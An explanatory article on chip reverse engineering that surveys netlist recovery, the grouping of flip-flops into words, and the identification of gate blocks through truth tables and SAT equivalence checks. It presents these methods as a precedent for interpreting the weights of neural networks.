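# Chip Reverse Engineering and Hardware Trojan Detection as a Precedent for Interpreting Neural Networks

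## What a gate-level netlist is and what it leaves out

A digital chip stores and combines bits using a very large number of tiny circuits. A gate-level netlist is a list of those circuits and the wires that join them. Design software produces a netlist before the chip is made, and an analyst can also recover one from a finished chip whose maker never published the design. Recovering netlists and working out what they do is called hardware reverse engineering. Companies use it to look for copied designs, and security researchers use it to find weak ciphers or hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip.

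Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a similar task. They have a complete description of a trained network, including every weight, and want to know what its parts compute. Chip researchers have published results on their version of the problem for about two decades, including many on where their methods fail. Whether those results apply to neural networks depends first on what a netlist contains and what it leaves out.

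### Gates, flip-flops and the clock

A gate computes a Boolean function of a few bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one of them is, and a two-input XOR gate when exactly one is. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. NAND and NOR gates are AND and OR gates with the output inverted.

Gates have no memory, so a chip uses flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. A clock signal alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and on each tick every flip-flop copies the bit at its input and holds it until the next tick. Between ticks, the gates compute new values from the stored bits and the chip's inputs, and the flip-flops store the results at the next tick. A wire's fan-in cone is the set of all gates that feed it, traced back to flip-flops or chip inputs.

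Designers describe a large chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a language such as Verilog, rather than gate by gate. RTL code lets them work with words, which are groups of bits treated as one value, and with registers, which are rows of flip-flops that hold a word. They can write arithmetic with the usual signs and divide the design into named modules that contain other modules. A program then performs synthesis on the code. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, part of the manual for the open-source synthesis program Yosys, defines synthesis as the automatic conversion of a high-level representation of a circuit into a functionally equivalent low-level one. Other software then positions the gates and routes the wires between them. This produces the layout, a file of the shapes that the factory will print on silicon, layer by layer.

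### One line of code followed down to gates

The Verilog line `always @(posedge clk) count <= count + 1;` describes a counter that goes up by one at each clock tick. If the designer declares `count` as a word of `WIDTH` bits and sets `WIDTH` to 4, the counter runs from 0 to 15 and starts again.

The synthesis program reads the line, drops any comments and replaces `WIDTH` with 4. The result is a four-bit register and an adder, both still represented as operating on whole words rather than single bits. Yosys' *Synthesis in detail* calls this stage coarse-grain. It places the commands that handle memories and state machines (circuits that step through a fixed set of states) here because they rely on information that the later, single-bit form no longer has.

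Next the program replaces the adder by gates. With q0 as the lowest bit of the count and q3 as the highest, the four bits to store at the next tick are:

```
next q0 = NOT q0
next q1 = q1 XOR q0
next q2 = q2 XOR (q1 AND q0)
next q3 = q3 XOR (q2 AND q1 AND q0)
```

Each bit flips when all the bits below it are 1, which is how carrying works in binary. The two AND terms share a gate, so the counter needs six gates and four flip-flops (FF). With the names gone and the order shuffled, the flat netlist might look like this:

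```
XOR(n3, n8)  -> n14        FF(n14) -> n3
AND(n3, n8)  -> n2         FF(n7)  -> n5
XOR(n5, n9)  -> n7         FF(n1)  -> n12
NOT(n8)      -> n10        FF(n10) -> n8
AND(n2, n12) -> n9         XOR(n12, n2) -> n1
```

A patient reader can still find the counter by noticing that n8 flips on every tick, n3 flips when n8 is 1, and so on. On a real chip these ten entries lie among hundreds of thousands of others, and they may look quite different. The example library in Yosys' *Mapping to cell libraries* has only five kinds of cell (a buffer, NOT, NAND, NOR and a flip-flop), so the XOR gates above would have to become small groups of NAND and NOR gates. Asking the program for higher speed or smaller area changes the list again. The program also usually flattens the design, replacing each module with its contents and then optimising across the old boundaries, so a gate can end up serving two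 modules.

These losses affect how the circuit is described, not what it does. Anyone can simulate a correct netlist and get the right value on every output at every tick. *HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reverse engineering by AI agents, treats the design flow as a chain of steps that each discard information. Synthesis drops names, hierarchy, word-level structure and generator parameters. In the counter, the word `count` has become four unrelated wires and the plus sign has become six gates. The netlist describes only a four-bit counter, whereas the source code could generate counters of any width. Placement and routing then turn connections into geometry. If the maker sells the part without a manual, its programming model (which register a driver must write to, and in what order) is also lost.

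Some of this cannot be recovered even in principle. In four-bit arithmetic, adding 1 and subtracting 15 give the same result, so no analysis of the gates can establish which one the designer wrote. That hardly matters for most purposes. What the counter is used for matters more, but the ten entries are the same whether it times a delay or steps through a memory, so an analyst can tell only from the surrounding circuitry. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the well-structured form of a netlist with the specification of a complex chip, which "rather resembles a story".

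Design files can keep some names through to the layout, but the silicon contains none. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, therefore assume that the analyst has the flattened netlist but does not know the module hierarchy, the synthesis options or the names of gates and signals.

### Getting a netlist back from a chip

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides the process of recovering a netlist from a chip into five stages. First, the analyst removes the package, often with acid, and strips the chip's layers one at a time by etching, polishing or ion beam. The analyst then photographs each layer with an electron microscope as a grid of overlapping tiles. Next, software stitches the tiles together and stacks the layers so that the vertical connections line up. In the fourth stage, segmentation,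 image-recognition software marks the wires, vertical connections and transistors. In the last stage, extraction, a program identifies the gates, for instance by comparing them with pictures of known gates, and traces the wires between them.

The process destroys the chip and introduces errors. A speck of dust can hide a connection, and two wires close together can merge in the image and become a short circuit in the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. Academic work also lags well behind industry. Most papers that state a manufacturing generation cover those from 180 to 28 nanometres, which date from 1999 to 2010, and none covers the newest type of transistor. In *HAWKEYE*, a 2024 paper on finding ciphers in netlists, Leander, Paar and colleagues estimate that the work takes weeks or months with skilled staff and expensive equipment,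 though they add that several firms sell the service.

Nearly every modern chip contains test circuitry that can load chosen bits into the flip-flops, run one clock cycle and read out the result. Azriel and colleagues explain that an analyst can use this circuitry to learn an approximation of the logic between the flip-flops without opening the package. Someone who has the layout file, as a chip factory does, doesn't need a microscope, because the file contains the exact shapes. Zhou and colleagues regard extracting the netlist from a layout file as mechanical.

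A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its owner can configure to act as almost any digital circuit. The circuit is described in a configuration file called the bitstream, whose format manufacturers mostly keep secret. To decode it, researchers build two designs that differ in a single element and check which bits differ between the two files. After enough of these comparisons, they can translate a whole file into a netlist. Leander and colleagues call the process well understood. Karadağ and colleagues are more critical. They note that several papers report 100% accuracy from tests on circuits as small as a three-bit adder, and that the open-source projects that do work, such as Project X-Ray, do not cover everything on the device. But reading a file avoids the errors that dust can cause in images of a physical chip, and an analyst who understands the format well can recover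 an error-free netlist.

### From 400 gates to hundreds of millions

In 2008 Nohl, Evans and colleagues published *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, the first detailed account of how to recover a secret cipher from silicon alone. They studied the Mifare Classic, a contactless card chip with more than a billion units sold, used in London's Oyster card and many door locks. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, polished the chip down layer by layer with very fine abrasive, and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types, so once they had marked an example of a type, software could find all the others.

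They looked for the cipher instead of trying to understand the whole chip. They knew that it needed a 48-bit register and a number of XOR gates, and found both in one corner, next to a circuit that looked like a random number generator because it had an output but no input. The cipher took up about 400 gate equivalents (one equivalent is the area of a two-input NAND gate). They traced its wires largely by hand and caught their errors by checking the result against statistical properties that any reasonable cipher should have. The talk *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Starbug and Nohl, 2008) puts the number of connections they traced at about 1,500.

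The netlist still did not show which inputs entered the cipher, or in what order, because the team had left out the control logic. Nohl and colleagues point out that even the complete circuit would not have settled this, since it does not show what data the memory cells hold. They found the answer by changing the key and the identity number together and recording which combinations still let a reader authenticate itself to the card.

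Leander and colleagues say that today's digital chips usually have at least a few hundred thousand gates, and that those in phones and laptops often have hundreds of millions. A chip with hundreds of millions of gates is at least 250,000 times the size of the Mifare cipher. People cannot trace circuits by hand at this scale, or do much else that requires looking at every gate.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver can do much of this work instead. Given a Boolean formula, it either finds inputs that make the formula true or proves that there are none. To compare two circuits, an engineer feeds both the same inputs, joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, and has the solver search for an input that makes any of those gates output 1. Such an input is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the circuits are equivalent. Trying every input would be impractical because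 even a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> of them. The solver sets bits one after another, and when it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the cause and rules out every other case with the same fault. No known method is fast on every formula, but formulas from real circuits are often manageable. Karadağ and colleagues list SAT solving among the standard ways to confirm a guess about what an unknown block computes.

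### Neural networks as an object of reverse engineering

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its units, or neurons, usually form layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed as the network runs. Nobody chooses the weights, which number in the hundreds of billions in large language models. Instead, a training program starts with random weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a little that way. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

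A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or the plural form of a word. It often corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a particular mixture of neurons. Some neurons, such as the curve detectors and car detectors found in the image classifier InceptionV1, match one recognisable property. Many others respond to several things with no obvious connection. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by finding its features and working out how the weights compute some features from others.

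Interpreting a neural network is usually compared to reverse engineering software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah likened a network's parameters (its weights and similar trained numbers) to a compiled program, the binary file that a processor runs. The network's architecture then corresponds to the processor, its activations to the program's memory, and a feature to a variable. Olah argues that a large program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them, but reverse engineers do understand such programs by reading the code, which is a finite description. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but reading them requires first splitting the activations into parts that make sense separately, as a reverse engineer splits memory into variables.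 Olah regards this as arguably the central task, and expects interpreting a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

A flat netlist may be a closer comparison to a neural network's weights than a program binary is. A binary has lost its variable names, but an instruction to add two 32-bit numbers still identifies the operation and the size of the values. Synthesis removes both kinds of information from a netlist. Zhou and colleagues conclude that hardware differs from software in this respect in kind, not just in degree, and Leander and colleagues mention that binaries often contain other aids that netlists lack, such as data types and readable text. Weights lack these aids too. A network's architecture specifies which multiplications and additions take place, but not what any of them is for, much as knowing the rules for AND and XOR gates is not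 enough to tell that six of them form a counter.

A netlist is in some respects easier to interpret than a neural network. Every wire carries exactly one bit, so recovering a multi-bit word means choosing the right wires, whereas a network's feature can be spread over many neurons that also take part in other features. Every netlist also began as words and modules that people chose, so an analyst can assume that an orderly description once existed and, in an experiment, can compare the recovered description with the original code. Training a network leaves no original description to compare with.

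## Grouping single bits into words and registers

An analyst who wants to understand a flat netlist usually starts by recovering its words. Once 32 flip-flops are grouped into one register, the gates around them can be read as an operation on a 32-bit number, which leaves far fewer objects to think about. But the netlist doesn't mark which flip-flops belong together, so the analyst has to divide them into groups that each match one register in the lost RTL code. There are 4,140 ways to divide eight flip-flops into groups and more than 50 trillion ways to divide twenty, so programs rely on regularities that synthesis tends to preserve.

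These regularities come from how designers write RTL code. A line that adds two words, or copies one into another, treats every bit nearly the same way, so the bits of a word tend to have similar fan-in cones. The flip-flops of a register usually load and reset together, so they share a clock and control signals such as the enable signal, which controls when they take a new value. Their data also tends to come from the same source registers and go to the same destination registers.

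None of these cues is enough alone. Suppose that registers A and B hold four bits each and share an enable signal. When the signal is 1, A loads the value of a third register, C, and B loads A + B. Grouping by control signals puts all eight flip-flops of A and B in one group. Fan-in cones are also an imperfect guide, because they differ between the bits of B. The lowest bit of the sum depends only on the lowest bits of A and B, while the highest depends on all eight bits because of the carries.

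### WordRev: matching bit slices and propagating words

*WordRev* (2013) derives words from the gates between flip-flops. As *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the method, WordRev first looks for wires whose nearby logic has the same shape, which reduces the number of comparisons, and then uses cuts to compare what the logic computes. A cut of a wire is a set of earlier wires whose values determine its value. If the cut is small, the logic in between is a Boolean function of a few inputs, which a program can compare exactly with other functions.

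*Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up paper by the same group, gives more detail. The group's program lists every cut of up to six wires, on average 15 to 35 per gate, and matches the resulting functions, in any input order, against a library of bit slices, the one-bit pieces that make up word operations. One slice computes the carry in an adder, which is 1 when at least two of the slice's three inputs are 1. In the example, the logic for A + B contains a chain of these slices, each passing its carry to the next. Finding the chain reveals an adder and the order of its bits. It doesn't show which of the two bits added at each position belongs to A, because addition treats them alike, but B's flip-flops also receive the sum, which distinguishes B from A. The slices of a multiplexer, which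 chooses between words, share a select signal instead of forming a chain. In one processor's floating-point unit, the program found 37 adders or subtractors and 140 multiplexers.

Each known word can then lead to others. Take a circuit that outputs the inverse of word u when a control wire c is 0, and the inverse of word v when c is 1. If the program already knows u, it proceeds as follows:

1. It guesses a target word by collecting the outputs of gates that u feeds, grouped by gate type and input port.
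2. It looks for possible control wires among those that feed every bit of the target through a few gates.
3. It simulates the circuit with the symbol D on every bit of u, X (unknown) on most other inputs, and each combination of 0s and 1s on up to three control wires at a time.
4. It accepts the target if every bit comes out as D or NOT D.

An AND gate with inputs D and 1 outputs D, and one with inputs X and 0 outputs 0, so the unknown value X often doesn't affect the output. Here the test succeeds when c is 0, and the program can continue from the new word. It can also work backwards from a word to its sources.

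*WordRev* demonstrated the approach on several open-source designs and on a system-on-a-chip (a processor and its supporting circuits on one chip) of about 400,000 cells. Subramanyan and colleagues report that their full set of algorithms, which also recognises counters and memories, identified the function of 45% to 93% of the gates in their test circuits. On a chip with over 375,000 gates and similar elements, the algorithms covered 68% of those left after simplification. These percentages count the gates placed in recognised components and do not measure how many of the recovered words are correct.

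### RELIC: scoring similarity to find control bits

Some flip-flops hold data, and others hold the state of the control logic, such as which step of a procedure the chip has reached. Meade, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, separate the two with a program called RELIC. They assume that a data flip-flop belongs to a word, so at least one other flip-flop should have a similar fan-in cone (the logic that feeds its input). A control flip-flop is more likely to have a fan-in cone unlike that of any other flip-flop.

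RELIC first rewrites the netlist with only AND, OR and NOT gates and merges adjacent gates where it can, so that the same function is more likely to have the same structure. It then scores pairs of flip-flops from 0 to 1 by working backwards through their logic. Two gates of different types score 0. If the types match, RELIC scores every input of one gate against every input of the other in the same way, and links inputs whose score reaches a threshold. It pairs off as many linked inputs as possible, then divides the number of pairs by the number of inputs on the larger gate. A three-input AND gate and a two-input AND gate with two matching pairs therefore score 2/3. The comparison stops at a chosen depth, where RELIC compares only the number of inputs. Finally, it counts each flip-flop's close matches, and one match is normally enough to classify the flip-flop as data.

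Meade and colleagues report accuracy of 100% on an AES cipher with 12,576 gates, 95.3% on an RSA circuit with 2,139, 89.1% on an 8051 microprocessor with 6,590, and 79.6% on an RS232 serial interface with only 168. RELIC found all the control flip-flops, so the errors were data flip-flops that it classified as control. On the serial interface, it marked about a third of the 59 flip-flops as control when only a tenth were. The researchers think this happened because the design joins two independent modules.

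*ReIGNN* (2021) lists three thresholds and a search depth that the user of RELIC has to choose. On the 8051, Meade and colleagues reduced the depth because the fan-in cones were large, found that too many flip-flops then looked alike, and raised a threshold to compensate. An analyst with an unknown chip has no correct answer to guide such changes. A later version, fastRELIC, runs up to 100 times faster, but Azriel and colleagues report accuracies from 23.53% to 100% on designs of 4,000 to 50,000 gates, and warn that poorly chosen settings greatly change the success rate.

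More recent methods learn to recognise similar logic. ReIGNN uses a graph neural network, which computes a description of each circuit element from its neighbours, and then corrects some of the network's predictions by analysing the circuit's structure. ReBERT (2025) adapts BERT, a language model, to predict whether bits belong to the same word. Karadağ and colleagues describe both BERT-style models and RELIC as ways to measure the similarity of the logic around each bit.

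*RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces up to six levels of logic behind each flip-flop and trains a graph neural network to compress the result into a single number. Flip-flops with almost equal numbers form a group, and those in groups of fewer than four count as control. The researchers tested the method on each of 19 designs after training it on the other 18. On average, it found 100% of the control flip-flops, but only 30.49% of those it marked as control were correct, compared with roughly 19% for fastRELIC and ReIGNN, which the researchers reimplemented because they could not obtain the original programs.

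The largest design, with 1.3 million gates, shows why overall accuracy can mislead. Only 10 of its 113,432 flip-flops were control flip-flops. RELIC-GNN found all 10 and had an accuracy of 98.47%, but only 0.58% of the flip-flops it marked as control were correct, which implies that it marked about 1,700. Labelling every flip-flop as data would have been 99.99% accurate and found none of the control flip-flops. Narrowing the search to 1,700 flip-flops helps someone who will check them further, but it is far from recovering a control register.

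### DANA: splitting and merging groups of flip-flops

*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program, DANA, that ignores what the gates compute. The program replaces all the logic between two flip-flops with an arrow from the first to the second. Flip-flops with arrows into a given flip-flop are its predecessors, and those it points to are its successors. DANA groups flip-flops together only if they have the same clock and control signals and appear to be at the same stage in the flow of data.

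DANA starts with every flip-flop in its own group and applies nine passes in pairs. Some passes merge groups that share predecessors, successors or control signals, or have matching numbers of neighbours. Others split a group whose members have different predecessor or successor groups. Each pair of passes produces a division of the flip-flops, and DANA combines these divisions by vote. Groups that occur often have priority, but among those with nearly equal votes, DANA picks the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. It then repeats the process from the combined result until an earlier result recurs.

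The example with registers A and B shows how the passes correct each other, if the rule about stages is left aside. Merging by control signals puts all eight flip-flops in one group. Splitting by predecessors then separates A, which receives data from C, from B, which receives data from the group of eight. B stays whole because DANA compares predecessor groups rather than single flip-flops. Bit 0 of B has two predecessors and bit 3 has eight, so comparing single flip-flops would break B into four pieces. Once A and B are separate groups, every bit of B has the same two predecessor groups, A and B, so the division is stable. If B feeds only itself, splitting by successors would not have separated A from B, since both send data only to the group of eight.

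To score DANA, Albartus and colleagues took the correct groups from signal names that the program could not use. One measure, purity, falls when a recovered group mixes bits from different registers. The other, normalised mutual information (NMI), also falls when a register ends up in pieces. Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues define it as

NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / ((H(U) + H(V)) / 2)

where U is the recovered grouping, V is the correct one, H is the information needed to say which group a flip-flop is in, and I is the information the two groupings share. For A and B, a single group of eight gives an NMI of 0 and a purity of 0.5. Eight groups of one give an NMI of 0.5 and a purity of 1, although they recover nothing. The table shows DANA's results for five of the nine designs, in the versions synthesised for fixed chips rather than FPGAs.

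| Design | Gates | Flip-flops | NMI / purity without hints | NMI / purity with expected register sizes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DES cipher | 19,217 | 1,976 | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| AES cipher | 144,303 | 6,720 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| SHA-3 hash function | 15,876 | 2,245 | 0.67 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 |
| ibex processor | 12,751 | 2,354 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| OpenTitan system-on-a-chip | 90,688 | 22,134 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.91 |

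These are strong results, and DANA needs no thresholds from the user. It analysed OpenTitan in under three minutes on a server. But a high NMI is weaker evidence of correct grouping on a large design. If all 22,134 of OpenTitan's flip-flops belonged to 32-bit registers, leaving every one ungrouped would already give an NMI of about 0.79 by the formula above. Karadağ and colleagues could run the published program but could not reproduce the paper's main results. They attribute most such failures in their review to missing test materials.

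*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) applied DANA to an FPGA in the iPhone 7 and reported recovering 118 registers containing 1,342 bits. Knowing which bits belong to a word does not reveal their order, and the study could order the bits in only 71% of the groups of pins it examined outside the control logic. Grouping is still the first step in newer work such as *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), which groups flip-flops by enable signals and connections before giving their logic to language models.

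### Merged logic, control bits and irregular words

Synthesis often merges logic across module boundaries, which can make the bits of a word look less alike. This affects DANA less than methods that compare gates, because DANA keeps only the connections between flip-flops. When Albartus and colleagues added the shape of the logic as a cue, results got worse on virtually all designs. Merging is especially common on FPGAs, where each lookup table, a small memory that can compute any function of a few bits, absorbs several gates. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the dedicated carry circuits that FPGAs use for arithmetic. The pins of these circuits have a fixed order, which gives the order of the bits. The paper's full set of methods assigned between 34% and 100% of a netlist's elements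 to a known operation or module, depending on the design.

Optimisation can also remove part of a word. The program counter in OpenTitan's processor holds an instruction address, which is always even, so synthesis leaves out the lowest bit and the register has 31 bits instead of the expected 32. Albartus and colleagues set DANA to favour 31-bit registers, which narrowed the search for the program counter from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

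Control bits are harder to group because they are less regular. DANA's vote discourages groups smaller than eight bits, which suits data but makes a state register of three or four bits harder to recover. Other methods look for feedback, since a state machine's next state depends on its current one. But B in the example also feeds back into itself, as does every counter. Karadağ and colleagues point out that in real designs, feedback often joins control and data into one large loop instead of leaving the state machine in a small loop of its own. Azriel and colleagues consider reliable identification of state registers an unsolved problem.

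How a designer encodes a state also affects what a reverse engineer finds. A machine with five states can store a binary number in three flip-flops, or use five flip-flops of which exactly one is 1 at any time, known as one-hot encoding. In both cases, the logic can differ from bit to bit. If several one-hot bits happen to have similar logic, RELIC may misclassify them as data. Status registers are also difficult, because a designer may put an error flag, a carry flag and a "buffer full" flag in one word for convenience, although different circuits set them at different times. The circuit's structure gives no good reason to group these bits, yet separating them would be scored as a mistake if the scoring is based on signal names.

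The DES result in the table shows the opposite problem. For each of the cipher's 16 rounds, DANA combined a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit halves of the data into one 120-bit group. All the flip-flops shared the same clock and control signals, and the registers moved through the rounds together. Albartus and colleagues argue that this grouping is not really wrong, since it shows the rounds correctly, and DANA separated the three registers once it had their expected sizes. These methods find bits that the circuit treats alike, which may not match the words in the source code because those are partly a designer's choice. The two usually match in arithmetic and data storage, which helps explain why recovery works best there.

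Errors in the netlist also make grouping harder. Karadağ and colleagues observe that almost all published methods assume a perfect netlist, even though imaging a chip rarely produces one. A single false connection can give one bit of a register an extra predecessor, so a method may fail to group it with the other bits.

### Why connection density is a weaker cue

Another approach is to look for parts of a circuit with many internal connections and few to the rest. Researchers have also applied this approach to the weights of neural networks. Azriel and colleagues describe two common versions. Minimum-cut methods divide the circuit where the fewest wires cross, and a variant called NCut also takes into account how many wires lie inside each part. The Louvain method starts with every gate in its own cluster and repeatedly merges neighbours when that increases modularity, a score for how strongly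 connections concentrate inside clusters.

Connection density can be a misleading guide to which flip-flops form a word. In the example, there are 10 connections from flip-flops in A to flip-flops in B, six between different flip-flops in B, and none within A. The bits of A form a word because they do the same job in parallel, which does not require them to exchange data. A method that looks for densely connected groups therefore has no basis for grouping them without B.

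Dense connection is a more plausible cue for whole modules, since chip designers tend to keep closely related functions together, but Azriel and colleagues say that even there the link between density and function is "yet to be proven". A memory block may have few connections among its own cells, while a shared bus connects many modules that do different things. One Louvain-based method also has a setting that controls the number and size of clusters, and its developers adjusted that setting for each case study.

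Physical distance can supply some of the missing information, because layout software tends to place related elements near each other. Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues grouped FPGA elements by location and by the similarity of their logic. Their average NMI across 13 designs was 0.73, and results were worse without location.

Grouping by word regularity is better justified than grouping by density or distance. When a designer writes an operation on 32-bit words, synthesis has to produce logic for all 32 bits, and much of the repetition usually survives optimisation. An analyst can also test a proposed word by checking whether its bits pass together through nearby logic, as *WordRev* does. The analyst has no similar test for a dense cluster until they have worked out what it computes.

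## Identifying what a block of gates computes

After recovering some words from the netlist, an analyst looks at the blocks of gates that take in one or two words and produce another, and works out which operation each block performs. Structural matching checks whether a block's gates and wires form the same pattern as a known circuit. Functional matching checks whether the block gives the same outputs as the known circuit for the same inputs, regardless of the pattern.

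A full adder, the circuit that handles one position in a binary addition, shows the difference. It adds one bit from each number (a and b) and the carry from the position below (c). The total is between 0 and 3, so the circuit has two output bits.

| a | b | c | sum | carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
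| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is the XOR of the three bits, and the carry is their majority. A synthesis program can build the carry in several ways, including these three:

```
(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)
(a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))
(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))
```

They have the same truth table but different gates.

### Matching the pattern of gates

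The exact form of structural matching is subgraph isomorphism. The program tries to match each gate of a known pattern to a different gate in the netlist so that all the gate types and connections agree. A full adder needs five gates if it uses the second carry circuit, which can share its XOR gate with the sum. There are about 10<sup>25</sup> ways to choose five gates in order from a netlist of 100,000. A program can rule out nearly all of them by starting at an XOR gate and following its wires, so small patterns are quick to find. Large patterns are harder. Zhao and Shamsi (2022), in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, note that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Karadağ and colleagues say that the computation this requires led researchers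 to move from exact matching to approximate measures of similarity.

Such a match is reliable, since the same gates wired in the same way compute the same function, but it misses many circuits that compute that function with different gates or wiring. A pattern made from the first carry circuit will not match the second. Zhao and Shamsi give the example of an XOR of two 8-bit words in which each of four XOR gates is replaced with an XNOR gate (an inverted XOR) and an inverter. The function is unchanged, but a structural matcher may report a 4-bit XOR and a 4-bit XNOR. If synthesis then moves an inverter into the neighbouring logic, that logic may stop matching too.

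### Matching truth tables

Subramanyan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing functions over the small cuts described earlier. Their program builds a cut of a gate's output by combining one cut from each of the gate's inputs. Suppose the carry comes from an OR gate whose inputs are g = a AND b and h = c AND (a XOR b). One cut of the carry is {g, h}, and the function over that cut is OR. Another cut is {a, b, c}. Computing the carry for all eight combinations of a, b and c gives the last column of the table above, whichever of the three carry circuits the chip uses.

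A truth table with three inputs has eight rows, and each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible functions. Many differ only in the order of their inputs, and treating those as the same leaves 80 classes. If the program can also invert the inputs and the output, only 14 classes remain. Fewer classes make the library smaller, but they also merge operations that an analyst wants to tell apart. For example, the borrow in a subtraction is the majority of NOT a, b and the previous borrow, so it belongs to the same class as the carry in an addition. The program therefore has to record which inputs it inverted.

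Truth tables become impractical for larger blocks because each extra input doubles the number of rows. The program's limit is six inputs, which need 64 rows. It can still recognise an ordinary adder as a chain of full adders. Some fast adders contain no such chain, because they compute each carry directly from the input words instead of from the previous carry. To identify blocks like these, Subramanyan and colleagues take all the logic between two known words and an output word, and compare the entire block with a library of operations.

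### Working out which input is which

To compare a block with a library circuit, the program has to match the block's input wires to the circuit's inputs. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, and 16 unlabelled inputs have about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> orderings. Trying them all at a million per second would take about eight months.

Karadağ and colleagues point out that low input bits usually affect more outputs than high ones, which rules out most of these orderings. An 8-bit adder has nine outputs, including the final carry. The lowest bit of each number can affect all nine, the next bit eight, and so on up to the highest bit, which can affect only two. Counting the outputs that each input affects sorts the 16 inputs into eight pairs. This leaves 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 orderings, which differ only in which member of each pair belongs to which number. All of them are correct for addition, because swapping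 two bits in the same position doesn't change the sum. Swapping can change the result of a subtraction, but if the analyst has already grouped the bits into registers, only two orderings remain.

Simulation gives another cue, because if exactly one input of an adder is 1, exactly one output is 1, in the same position. Narayanan and colleagues also describe a method called permutation-independent equivalence checking, which doesn't require the bit order in advance. Its developers tested it successfully on a standard set of benchmark circuits and on several academic designs for arithmetic logic units (ALUs), the parts of a processor that perform arithmetic and logic.

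These cues depend on the bits playing different roles. A memory or an ordinary register stores every bit in the same way, so its structure doesn't reveal their order. Subramanyan and colleagues could determine the bit order of the memories and registers they found only in some cases, by carrying it over from a nearby adder or subtractor.

### Proving that two circuits are equivalent

Once the inputs are matched, an equivalence check can determine whether the guess is right by using a SAT solver to search for an input on which the two circuits differ. Suppose the library circuit is the majority function and the block computes (a AND b) OR (c AND a). The solver returns a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, for which the block outputs 0 and the majority function outputs 1.

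If the block computes (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)), no input makes the two circuits disagree. The solver can prove this with two cases that together cover all eight inputs. When a and b are equal, both circuits output that shared value, and when a and b differ, both output c. A larger block may require a great many cases, but the result is still a proof. Researchers who interpret large neural networks do not have this kind of exact check.

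A counterexample is less conclusive. It proves that the two circuits differ as the analyst has connected them, but the block might still be an adder with its inputs in the wrong order or a few gates missing. The solver may also run out of time, especially on large multipliers.

Many blocks do different things depending on their control inputs. An ALU may add when its control bits are 00 and subtract when they are 01. For a block C with data inputs x and control inputs y, and a library circuit R, the question becomes:

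∃y ∀x: C(x, y) = R(x)

The test is whether some setting of the control inputs makes the block match the library circuit for every value of the data. This takes a more powerful kind of solver, one that handles quantified Boolean formulas. Subramanyan and colleagues used one to identify the 8-bit ALU of an 8051 microprocessor, which adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on the control setting.

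The program checks circuits with memory in a similar way. To find counters, it first looks for a series of flip-flops in which each one receives signals from itself and all the lower ones. A SAT solver then checks that each bit flips exactly when all the lower bits are 1 (or all are 0, for a counter that counts down), and that every bit has the same enable and reset conditions. The initial search only guesses from the circuit's structure, but the SAT check is exact. The program found five counters in the 8051.

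### How much of a chip these methods cover

An earlier paper, *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013), tested the approach on eight designs with a total of 39,136 gates. In under 16 minutes, the program placed about 78% of the gates in recognised components. The share ranged from 51% for a voting machine controller with 1,291 gates to 93% for a 16-bit processor with 6,986 gates. The three largest designs did better than most because they consist largely of repeated slices that process data, while the smaller designs contain a larger share of irregular control logic.

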